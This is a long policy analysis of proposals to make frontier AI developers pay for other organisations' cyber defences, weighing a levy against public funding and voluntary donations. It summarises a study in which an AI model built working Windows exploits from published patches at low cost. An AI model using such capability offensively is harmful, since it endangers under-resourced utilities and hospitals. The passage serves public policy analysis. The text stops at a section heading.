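# Levies on AI developers to fund cyber defences for other organisations: precedents and the case for and against

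## What a cyber-defence levy on AI developers would be

A cyber-defence levy on AI developers is a proposed charge that would require frontier AI developers to help pay for the computer security of other organisations. Frontier developers are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law would reserve the proceeds for hospitals, utilities, local councils, small firms and the maintainers of widely used software, few of which helped build such models.

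No government appears to have enacted such a levy by early December 2026. After eight technology companies urged the world that month to move to stronger encryption, the British Liberal Democrat politicians Davey and Collins (2026) called on governments, in *Big Tech's Protection Racket*, to make large technology firms pay for the move. Taxes on the AI industry for other purposes are further along. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several American proposals and one measure that lawmakers have approved, Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use.

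### How a flaw becomes an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Suppose staff at a rural water utility adjust the pumps from home through a remote-access program that mishandles one kind of message. An attacker who knows this can search the internet for machines running the program and send each one a message that makes it carry out the attacker's commands. The attacker can then lock the utility's files and demand a ransom, copy customer records, or try to reach the computers that control the pumps. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access.

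The program's maker can remove the flaw with a patch, a change to the software, but the patch protects only those who install it. Publishing it increases the risk to everyone else, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, calls the time between a fix and its installation the "patch gap". Working backwards from a patch used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant fix.

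AI has shortened that work to hours. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, 21 patches for the core of Windows, along with the files an attacker could have obtained on the day of release. The model built eight complete exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Model use cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. On one of Microsoft's faster update services, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. Writing the exploit was the step that depended most on scarce expertise, but a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, and these flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine.

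Utilities and hospitals are badly placed for this change because industrial control systems and medical devices often accept updates only in fixed maintenance windows, or only from the vendor. Organisations in general are also slow to patch. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. In the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches it covers, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, more than by any other route. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI.

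### Cheaper repair, and where it stalls

Attackers and software makers can use the same skill to find flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs for a single version. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use the Firefox case to ask which parts of repair have become cheaper. They divide the cost into five parts: generating reports of possible flaws, checking the reports, working out how much harm each flaw could do, preparing a fix with its tests, and having maintainers review and release the fix.

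Models have made the first part very cheap and help with the others, but people still do much of the checking and releasing. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of checking by multiplying the number of reports by the hours each takes and the hourly wage. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, each takes an hour to check at $100, and one in ten is genuine. Checking then costs $1,000 for every real flaw, however little the model cost to run. If only one in fifty is genuine, checking costs $5,000 per real flaw. Volunteers who maintain free software are affected most, because models produce reports quickly and the volunteers have no extra time to check them.

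Organisations that use the software then have to install the finished patches. In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, and warned that some old systems may no longer be viable if nobody can secure them (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the problem mathematically as a queue of flaws that attract attackers until someone repairs them. In that model, defenders stay ahead only if AI speeds up both discovery and patching by enough to outpace the growth in attacks. A utility with one part-time technician gains little from faster discovery if it can't also patch faster.

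### Who pays for defence now

Operators pay most directly, for staff and equipment, and also lose working time. Software makers pay to write patches, and the larger ones reward outsiders who report flaws; Google paid them more than $17 million in 2025. Insurers cover part of policyholders' losses and recover the money through premiums. The state sets standards, issues warnings, pursues attackers and gives some grants.

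New York State officials estimated that security under the state's rules for water utilities would cost operators up to $150,000 a year for a system serving between 3,300 and 50,000 people, and as much as $5 million for a larger one, according to The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program*. A system with 3,300 customers that spent the full $150,000 would need about $45 a year from each of them, while a supplier to a million people could spend $5 million at $5 each. The state set up a $2.5 million grant pool. An equal split among its 318 publicly owned systems above the 3,300 threshold would give each less than $8,000, and officials conceded that ratepayers or taxpayers might have to cover the rest.

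Water utilities have particular trouble raising such sums. They are mostly run by local governments, earn too little to afford costly security tools, and are reluctant to raise prices, according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. New York's cyber chief told StateScoop that the $2.5 million programme was the first he knew of to fund cybersecurity alone in the water sector. David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cyber agency CISA, writes in Homeland Security Today's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that small water utilities, rural electric co-operatives and regional hospitals also lack dedicated security teams able to run advanced AI tools. He adds that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, left them out.

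### Who loses most

*Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gives a fuller account of how the losses may spread. Ransomware gangs prefer rich targets in sectors such as finance, health care and manufacturing, where halting operations is expensive and the victim can pay. The casino operator Caesars, for example, paid $15 million in 2023. If gangs keep to this pattern, large companies would probably suffer most from better attack tools.

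Surnow expects otherwise, because large companies can also buy the best protection. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos in its first two months, and about 200 after that, most of them multinationals. A small firm with access to a comparable model might still be unable to afford the running costs or the staff. Some prominent security researchers say the restrictions on publicly available versions leave them nearly useless for defence. An attack that costs a large company millions could also bankrupt a small one. Surnow concludes that the heaviest losses may fall on small firms in the United States and on firms abroad, which the White House has tried to bar from the strongest American models.

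Surnow bases this forecast on unequal resources and unequal access, and gives no figures for losses by size of firm. Data on victims is loosely consistent with the forecast. Small organisations made up 96% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, but the great majority of all firms are small, so the figure does not show that a small firm is at higher risk than a large one.

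The law tends to leave the losses from a cyberattack with whoever suffers them. Surnow notes that the attacked company usually faces the lawsuits, as Change Healthcare did after a ransomware attack exposed patients' data. Software makers have mostly avoided liability, and SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its product. Whether AI developers are liable for what others do with their models remains unsettled.

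### How a levy differs from other payments

A levy is a compulsory payment that a government charges a defined group of firms, with the proceeds earmarked (set aside by law) for a stated purpose. The levy base is the quantity on which the government charges the levy. For AI developers, it could be revenue, computing power or the amount of AI output sold. Many levies are legally taxes, such as American fuel taxes, which pay into a fund for highways.

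Suppose the rural water utility serves 4,000 households and needs $200,000 of security work: an inventory of its equipment, a barrier between the office network and the pumps, and replacements for controllers that no longer receive patches. The table shows who would pay under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the $200,000 of work | When the money moves |
|---|---|---|
| Present position | The 4,000 households, at $50 each, less any grant | When the utility decides to act |
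| Levy | Frontier AI developers, through an earmarked fund | On a regular schedule, whether or not a developer is at fault |
| General tax | Taxpayers at large | When the legislature votes the money |
| Regulator's fee | The households; the fee covers the cost of supervising developers | On a regular schedule |
| Fine | The households; the fine normally goes to the treasury | After a developer breaks a rule |
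| Damages | The households at first; a court may later make a responsible party compensate them for harm | After an attack, and usually after years in court |
| Insurance | The households, who also pay the premiums; the insurer pays towards losses | After an attack that the policy covers |
| Donation | Any company that chooses to give | When the donor chooses, and for as long |

A levy is the only arrangement for funding cyber defences before an attack that both requires AI developers to contribute and reserves the money for that purpose. A legislature can fund the same work from general taxation, but it can also spend the money elsewhere the following year. A donation may consist of usage credits (free or discounted use of the donor's own AI models), which cannot be spent on equipment such as a pump controller.

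Developers would pay the levy to the government, but they could raise their prices to pass part of the cost on to their customers, including any water utility that uses AI. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately bears the cost of a tax.

### Externalities and the polluter-pays principle

The economic argument for charging developers rests on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders and is missing from its price. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Because the owner does not pay for the laundry, the factory produces more smoke than it otherwise would. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities, and a charge that matches the harm is now called a corrective charge. The related polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes a harm should bear the cost of preventing or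 repairing it. Faivre and Cen count cyberattacks among the possible externalities of AI, arguing that developers profit from powerful models while victims pay for the losses, legal bills, insurance and extra security. The comparison with smoke is imperfect, since a criminal uses the model to do the damage, and another company usually wrote the flawed software. Models also benefit outsiders, as when they help Mozilla repair a browser, and a full account would have to set that benefit against the harm.

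### Three aims a levy may have

If a levy is meant to change what developers do, it has to be charged on something they can reduce, and it has to rise and fall with the danger. A flat percentage of revenue would not meet the second condition, since a developer that screened its users carefully would pay the same as one that did not. A charge tied to risky access would do better in principle, but somebody would have to put a price on attacks that have not yet happened. Faivre and Cen list this among the difficulties of taxing cyber harm, because nobody can say in advance which capabilities criminals will exploit.

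Another aim is to raise money for defence. The rate then does not have to match the harm, and a broad base that is easy to audit, such as revenue, is an advantage. The rural utility mainly needs the $200,000 to arrive, and more for maintenance in later years. A levy that worked well as a deterrent could leave it short of money, because the fund would shrink as developers cut back the activity being charged. Faivre and Cen discuss a narrower version of this aim, in which taxes on AI pay for public oversight of the industry, a smaller undertaking than paying for the defences of thousands of organisations.

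The remaining aim is to divide the cost fairly. Fairness could mean charging those who cause the harm or those who gain the most. Surnow observes that Anthropic's valuation and the demand for its models rose after it released Mythos, which created a threat and gave Anthropic part of the remedy to sell. On the second view, a charge on unusually high profits would be suitable even if it changed nobody's behaviour. It would matter a good deal, though, whether shareholders bore the charge or developers passed it on to small customers.

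### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement over a levy concerns who causes the cost. Attackers, makers of flawed software and operators who patch late all contribute, so the case for charging AI developers depends on how much their models add. Governments have long charged polluters for clean-up and telephone companies for rural service, but it is debatable whether either charge resembles a fund for cyber defence. Developers abroad and publishers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, might pay nothing even though attackers could use their models. A levy's value would also depend on what the money buys. If the rural utility spends its $200,000 on new controllers but has nobody to maintain them, it may be exposed again within a few years.

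## The case for making AI developers pay

The most direct demand that technology companies pay for other organisations' cyber defences came in December 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A legal scholar had proposed something similar two years earlier. Economic research published in July 2026 gives reasons for and against taxing AI more generally.

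### The encryption warning of December 2026

Computers use public-key cryptography to exchange secrets with strangers and to check who sent a message. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the user keeps secret. A browser uses this method to set up a secure connection to a bank, and a hospital's computers use it to check that a software update came from the manufacturer. The most common forms, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve in practice. Somebody who could solve them might read private messages or pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

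A powerful enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so governments have spent years preparing to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) told Congress that the move had to begin before such a computer existed, because attackers could copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

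On 2 December 2026 America's National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI had added to the danger. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). They added that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged those who run the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agencies also called it "incumbent upon industry and the government to work together" on the upgrade.

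Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice the same day, in a two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They said they were working to help organisations and governments make the change, but did not offer to pay for it.

People disagreed about how urgent this was. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*). Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

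On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and brought the upgrade of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

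The replacement may not be permanent either, so a fund that paid for the present upgrade might eventually have to pay for another. A few days before the warning, Anthropic published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices.

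### What Davey and Collins ask for

Davey and Collins want governments to jointly demand that "these big tech firms bear the cost" of organisations' move to post-quantum cryptography, rather than ordinary businesses and taxpayers. They accept that many organisations will only need to install their usual software updates. The expense arises where operators must replace old hardware, as in Britain's transport network.

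The Office of Management and Budget explains why such work is slow and costly. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old cryptography, and automated tools miss some of them, so staff must also search by hand. Some older equipment lacks the processing speed or memory for the new methods. Both ends of a connection also have to support the new methods. If a water utility's pump controllers cannot run them, upgrading its office computers may stop the two from communicating, so the utility has to replace the controllers or delay the upgrade.

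Davey and Collins do not say whether the companies would pay a tax, contribute to a fund or supply free upgrades, how the cost would be divided among them, or which organisations would qualify. A charge on all eight signatories would include companies that are not frontier AI developers, such as Cloudflare, which mainly runs internet infrastructure. It would also exclude any frontier developer that did not sign. Davey and Collins intend the measure to move the cost, and propose a separate international treaty to slow AI down.

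### The $7.1 billion estimate

To show the size of the bill, Davey and Collins cite a White House estimate that the upgrade would cost the US government $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. That estimate covers only the systems that federal agencies had prioritised. It excludes national security systems, for which defence and intelligence officials were preparing their own estimates, and everything outside the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget called the agencies' figures "a rough order of magnitude". A British minister said in October 2026 that the government did not yet have a central estimate for its own systems.

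The White House published the estimate in July 2024 because of the threat from quantum computers, more than two years before the AI companies' disclosures. The government therefore expected to spend the $7.1 billion anyway. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems, and 2035 for the rest.

This weakens the case for charging AI developers the full cost, but they could still owe something for making others upgrade sooner. Suppose a hospital planned to spend $1 million on the upgrade in 2035 and now has to do the work in 2030. At a 4% annual return, it could have covered the later bill by setting aside about $822,000 in 2030, so upgrading early costs it about $178,000. The extra cost could be much higher if the hospital had to scrap working equipment that it would otherwise have replaced with compatible models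 on its usual schedule. Davey and Collins ask the companies to pay for the upgrade itself, not just the extra cost of doing it early.

### Frazier's AI Superfund

The idea of recovering the cost of cyberattacks from AI developers predates the encryption warning. In *Building an AI Superfund*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) modelled his proposal on a Vermont law that charges large emitters of greenhouse gases for damage from climate change. He imagines a marked rise in cyberattacks over five years. If investigators could trace a meaningful share of them to advances in AI, the developers of the models involved would repay part of the public money spent on recovery. For example, if a state spent $10 million on recovery and traced a quarter of the damage to AI, the developers might owe $2.5 million.

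Such a charge falls somewhere between a levy and a claim for damages. Vermont's law imposes strict liability, so companies are responsible for harm whether or not they took reasonable care. Under an AI version, the state would not have to prove negligence either, but it would still have to connect the harm to particular products. The state would also collect the money only after the attacks, too late to pay for a hospital's defences against them. However, the prospect of being charged might persuade a developer to hold back a model likely to help attackers.

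Frazier considers the objection that only those who misuse a model should be held responsible. He replies that a car maker is liable for a defective car, sometimes even to bystanders, though not for a crash that the driver alone caused. In his view, developers that cannot make a model resistant to seriously harmful uses should not release it. This argument treats a model's usefulness to criminals as a defect. But the ability to find software flaws, which criminals can use, also helped Mozilla repair Firefox, and a developer that removed it would take it from defenders too.

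Frazier acknowledges that tracing attacks to AI is "a big assumption", and says the scheme would work only if officials could set each company's share fairly and accurately. He expects legal challenges like those facing Vermont, including the claim that the state is punishing conduct that was lawful at the time. He thought dividing the cost might be easier than it looked, because a handful of companies dominated the market; Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 large general-purpose models. But market share is a poor guide to responsibility for attacks, because a model with 100 million ordinary users may help fewer criminals than an obscure one with weak safeguards. A law with a fixed list of payers could also soon be out of date. Frazier's four companies did not include Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview caused much of the concern about cyberattacks in 2026.

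### Faivre and Cen on taxing AI

Faivre and Cen discuss many kinds of AI taxes, and cyberattacks are a small part of their subject. They argue that developers do not fully weigh the costs of attacks when deciding whether to release a model and who may use it. Because a charge to correct for these costs would be hard to set, they suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may suit powerful models with both helpful and dangerous uses.

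Under such a windfall tax, the law sets a level of ordinary profit and taxes only the profit above it. If a developer earned $3 billion and the law treated $2 billion as ordinary, a 20% tax would raise $200 million. The government would not have to trace any attacks. But the tax would not reward careful developers, and a developer that made a loss would pay nothing, even if criminals preferred its model. Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates for companies whose systems do well on safety tests, but warn that companies might learn to pass the tests while changing little else.

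They see practical advantages in using the tax system. Governments already have officials who collect and audit taxes, and companies know how to file returns. The US Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

But a tax could slow innovation or push companies to move operations to cheaper countries. Lawmakers would have trouble defining AI, and companies could relabel their products or split themselves up to avoid the tax. Large developers could lobby for exemptions that shifted the burden to smaller ones. Some developers might pay the tax and carry on as before, although this would matter less if the main aim were to raise money for a fund. Faivre and Cen conclude that taxes aimed at specific harms deserve serious attention alongside other rules, but they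 do not propose a fund for other organisations' cyber defences.

### Related proposals

AI companies have accepted some responsibility for helping defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the industry called on frontier developers in an open letter in August 2026 to give defenders "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially those who run critical infrastructure. It also called on governments to fund cyber defence. Supporters of a levy can cite the letter as agreement that developers should contribute, but the contributions it describes would be voluntary.

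Better-known American plans would tax AI for other purposes. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *AI for America*, proposes an AI Horizon Fund. Leading AI companies would pay into the fund, which would support worker training, energy and water infrastructure. Kelly wants Congress to authorise the spending on a lasting basis, so that it would not depend on each year's budget. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use, Faivre and Cen note. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the equity of companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund that could make annual payments to Americans, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

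### The argument step by step

The case for a levy combines claims about who causes the cost, who can afford it and how best to collect the money. A critic can accept some of these and reject others.

| Step in the argument | Main objection |
|---|---|
| 1. AI developers profit from abilities that make it more expensive for others to defend themselves. | The flaws existed already, and criminals, software makers and slow patchers share the blame. |
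| 2. The price of AI does not include those costs. | It also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, and courts could make developers pay for harm. |
| 3. Developers can afford to contribute. | They might pass the charge on to their customers. |
| 4. Many organisations cannot afford the defences they need. | Many others can, or will receive the fix in an ordinary update. |
| 5. Companies that profit while imposing costs on others should help to pay those costs. | Governments do not charge every company whose product criminals misuse. |
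| 6. A levy is the best way to collect the money. | Public money, voluntary help or lawsuits might work better, and developers abroad or publishers of open-weight models might escape the charge. |
| Conclusion: governments should charge AI developers a levy. | |

Software exploits are stronger evidence than the December discoveries that AI raises other organisations' costs. Organisations are hurrying to replace their encryption because of a warning about attacks that are not yet an immediate threat and that they would eventually have had to prepare for anyway. By contrast, exploits like those Mythos Preview built for Windows, at about $2,000 each, leave defenders less time to install patches.

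In the same example, if an attacker spends $2,000 on a model to write an exploit and the attack then costs a water utility $200,000, the developer's price includes none of that loss. Developers already bear part of the cost of preventing attacks by paying for safeguards against misuse, which Anthropic and OpenAI said in December they were increasing. A levy could give credit for effective safeguards if regulators could measure how effective they were.

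Davey and Collins call the technology giants "more than wealthy enough already", and Kelly points to the "enormous profits" of large AI companies. Google and Microsoft are more likely to fit these descriptions than younger developers, which can have high valuations and still lose money. Sanders's tax avoids this problem by taking shares instead of cash, but a fund would have to sell the shares, or wait for dividends, before it could pay for a utility's pump controller.

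Developers might also pass a levy on to their customers. If it raised AI prices by 2%, a water utility that spent $5,000 a year on AI would pay $100 more. That would hardly matter if the utility received a $200,000 grant, but a small shop with the same AI bill would pay the extra $100 and receive nothing. Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax could become regressive in this way, taking proportionately more from those with less.

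Many organisations need help, as the finances of small water utilities and Surnow's analysis of small firms suggest, but some need it much more than others. American and British officials aim to complete the encryption upgrade by the start of 2031, a target meant mainly for large organisations, infrastructure operators and companies with custom systems. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports a British security lecturer's view that 2035 might be soon enough for a small bakery. Davey and Collins do not mention a means test, so a large bank might qualify for help under their plan. The argument from need supports a narrower fund that would pay for a rural water utility but not a large bank.

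Even if developers ought to contribute, governments need a further reason to compel them. The best one is probably that defences need money every year and donors can stop giving at any time. A levy in only one country would tempt companies to move elsewhere, which supports the joint action that Davey and Collins want. However, agreement among many governments could take years, and some of the American upgrade deadlines fall in 2030.

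### Companies that also sell the remedy

Davey and Collins also argue that the companies have conflicts of interest. Some of the eight built AI models that can find new ways to attack encryption, and many of the eight sell the cloud services, devices and security tools that customers will buy in response. Davey and Collins compare the companies to people who fit the locks on a house, give out tools that could break them and then offer to sell stronger ones, and also to gangsters running a protection racket.

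The comparison does not fit the December discoveries well. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased models, reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. Government agencies called for a faster change to the new algorithms, and the companies endorsed the call. The new algorithms are public standards, so customers can buy products that use them from other suppliers.

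A cloud provider gains financially when a hospital replaces its old servers with rented ones, even if the provider has done nothing wrong. If the provider also develops AI that makes the old servers less safe, it profits from a problem it helped to create, and there is a case for asking it to give up some of the gain. That case is weaker for a company that sells security products but develops no such AI. Because of the secrecy, customers also cannot check for themselves how urgently they need to buy, which makes independent advice more important.

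The same conflict could arise in a levy fund. Suppose a hospital received a $200,000 grant and spent $120,000 of it on cloud services from a company that paid the levy. At a profit margin of 30%, the company would get back $36,000 as profit. The fund could limit this by requiring competitive bids or asking companies that pay the levy to supply their products at cost.

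## The case for public money and voluntary help instead

A critic of the levy can accept that rural utilities and small hospitals need help with security and still object to making AI developers pay for it. One alternative is for the state to organise the defences and fund them from general taxation. Another is to rely on the credits, engineers and donations that AI companies already offer, on the view that a law would take longer to produce as much help. Most of the people who made these arguments were writing about how to improve security, not about taxing AI, so using their arguments against a levy requires an extra inference.

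### Cyber defence as the state's job

In a July 2026 CyberScoop article, *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create*, Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for government leadership. The US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and then withdrawn them. Ji and Lohn think such controls can only delay the threat, because rivals soon catch up. Early research suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might already match leading American models at cybersecurity. They conclude that the only lasting answer is to invest in defence.

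AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but somebody has to check that the patches work and install them on fragile systems that are always running and have too few staff. At a rural water utility, that might mean testing a patch on a spare controller and keeping an engineer on site while the pumps restart. Ji and Lohn say many of the most urgent fixes "have nothing to do with AI". They want national leaders to measure the country's exposure, test how systems perform under attack and shorten recovery times. Operators also need trustworthy information about threats, which the federal government has traditionally provided by gathering intelligence from public bodies and private companies.

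Ji and Lohn accept that AI companies bear some responsibility, especially for threats their own technology creates, but say other companies and the government share it. In their view, a developer gains from a better reputation and from securing software it uses itself, but its main incentive is to limit its own liability and bad publicity, not to protect the public.

Ji and Lohn's argument is more about who should run cyber defence than about who should pay for it. A government could collect a levy from AI developers and give the proceeds to CISA, which could do what Ji and Lohn recommend. But their argument does weaken the claim that developers should pay for all of the work. If the utility has left its remote-access program on the factory password, it would need to fix that even if language models didn't exist.

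The main difficulty with relying on the state is that it can cut funding. Ji and Lohn also describe how the federal government cut resources at CISA and other agencies, and AI companies took over some of the work. Earmarking would partly protect a levy fund from such cuts, although a later legislature could repeal the earmark.

### Why taxpayers might pay

Another argument for public money is that repairs to free software fit the economic definition of a public good well. A public good is something that people who do not pay cannot easily be stopped from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in widely used code, every bank, hospital and utility whose products contain that code can have the fix.

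A criminal can make millions from one ransomware attack, but the gains from safer code are spread over so many users that each counts on the others to find the bugs. Brundage calls this a market failure in *Operation Patchlight*, a 2025 plan published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The argument for public money is that nearly everyone benefits, so everyone should pay. Brundage's plan would cost $2.4 billion over three years. If taxpayers bore all of it, that would be about $2.35 a year for each of some 340 million Americans.

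General taxation also avoids some of a levy's problems. The government does not have to trace attacks to particular models or define a frontier AI developer, and an income tax can take more from people with higher incomes.

Many of the weaknesses in these systems also predate the models that caused alarm in 2026. Brundage cites a finding that critical security updates for American hospital equipment took an average of 491 days to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that hackers backed by foreign states had spent years gaining footholds in infrastructure so that they could disrupt it. Countries usually pay for protection against hostile states out of general taxation.

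However, under the polluter-pays principle, whoever adds to a cost should pay for that part of it, even if everyone benefits from the repair. The case for taxpayer funding is therefore strongest for security work that organisations had already neglected and weakest for the costs AI has added. Suppose the rural utility would have needed $150,000 of its $200,000 of security work in any case, and needs the other $50,000 because AI has made attacks faster. Taxpayers could reasonably pay the $150,000 and developers the rest, if the two amounts could be separated.

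### Plans for public funding

Kertai and Castro wrote *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They asked Congress for a one-time $500 million matching-credit programme to support using frontier AI to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. They consider this a good investment because cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. They also want federal agencies and AI companies to test models together against realistic attacks and to share early intelligence about new techniques.

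Kertai and Castro do not say whose contributions the government would match. If it matched credits from AI developers dollar for dollar, $500 million of public money would bring in another $500 million of free AI use. If it matched spending by operators, a utility that wanted $40,000 of scanning would first have to find $20,000, and the poorest utilities might get nothing. Most of the public money spent on scanning would also go to AI developers. A taxpayer who blames those companies for the danger might find this harder to accept than a levy.

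Brundage proposes a larger programme that would draw on government, philanthropy and industry. It has three parts:

- $1.4 billion for the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can use and alter. Spending would rise from $100 million in the rest of 2025 to $1 billion in 2027. The money would pay for AI use and also for people to choose which projects to examine, inspect flaws and patches by hand, and contact maintainers.
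- $1 billion in quick grants to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for operators of critical infrastructure. Start-ups tend to neglect these customers because they are scattered and short of money.
- At least $1 billion a year for five years in free or cheap AI from frontier developers, on top of the $2.4 billion.

The government would negotiate with developers for their contribution. Unlike under a levy, developers would get something in return, such as faster approval of data centre sites. But the government would have less power to insist, and a company that did not need a new data centre might refuse.

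### What companies have pledged

The best argument for voluntary help is speed. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic offered credits, donations and early access to Mythos Preview, the model that made the help seem necessary. Partners such as Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase could start scanning their software at once. A legislature that began work on a levy that day would have had to decide who would pay, choose a levy base, pass the law and collect the money before it could spend anything.

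Some donations came before Glasswing. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's money for the non-profit body behind the Python programming language in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*. The foundation had withdrawn an application for a grant from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, the previous October. In March, seven technology companies and divisions jointly gave money to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), two programmes that support security work on free software (Linux Foundation, 2026).

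Later programmes added practical help to money and access. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check each finding by hand, and help maintainers write and test the fix. Its first participants included Python and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced credits for organisations that help such projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then offered by far the largest sum, as subsidised use of Daybreak, its range of cyber-defence models and products.

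| Date in 2026 | Donor and programme | Amount | Form | Recipients | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | $1.5 million | Cash | Python Software Foundation | Two years |
| 17 March | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | None given |
| 7 April | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Usage credits | Glasswing partners and other participants | The preview of the model |
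| 7 April | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | $4 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF and the Apache Software Foundation | One-off; paid by August |
| 22 June | OpenAI, Patch the Planet | No sum given | Engineers' time, ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and usage credits | Open-source maintainers | For each project, a week of engineering and six months of ChatGPT Pro |
| 21 August | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Usage credits | Organisations helping to secure open-source software | None given |
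| Before September | OpenAI, after attacks on American water systems | Up to $1 million | Usage credits, Daybreak access and technical help | Affected states and utilities | None given |
| 3 September | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised use of its own products, with training and support | Utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and maintainers | Six months, as a target |
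| 8 October | Anthropic, Cyber Mission | Unclear | Models, engineers, threat research and free software scans | Companies that protect infrastructure, and open-source maintainers | "Long-term" |

The cash in the table comes to at most $18 million, less than 2% of the total that has a dollar figure. The sum may be $15.5 million, because Anthropic may have announced one payment twice. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that $2.5 million of Anthropic's $4 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which also received the joint gift in March. Five corporate groups made that gift, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, and AWS gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of it. If the groups gave equal shares, Anthropic's was also $2.5 million.

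All of this cash went to organisations that maintain or support software. Utilities, hospitals and councils were offered AI access, training and technical help instead. They benefit when a software foundation fixes code they use, but they still have to pay their own staff to install the fix.

### The open letter of August 2026

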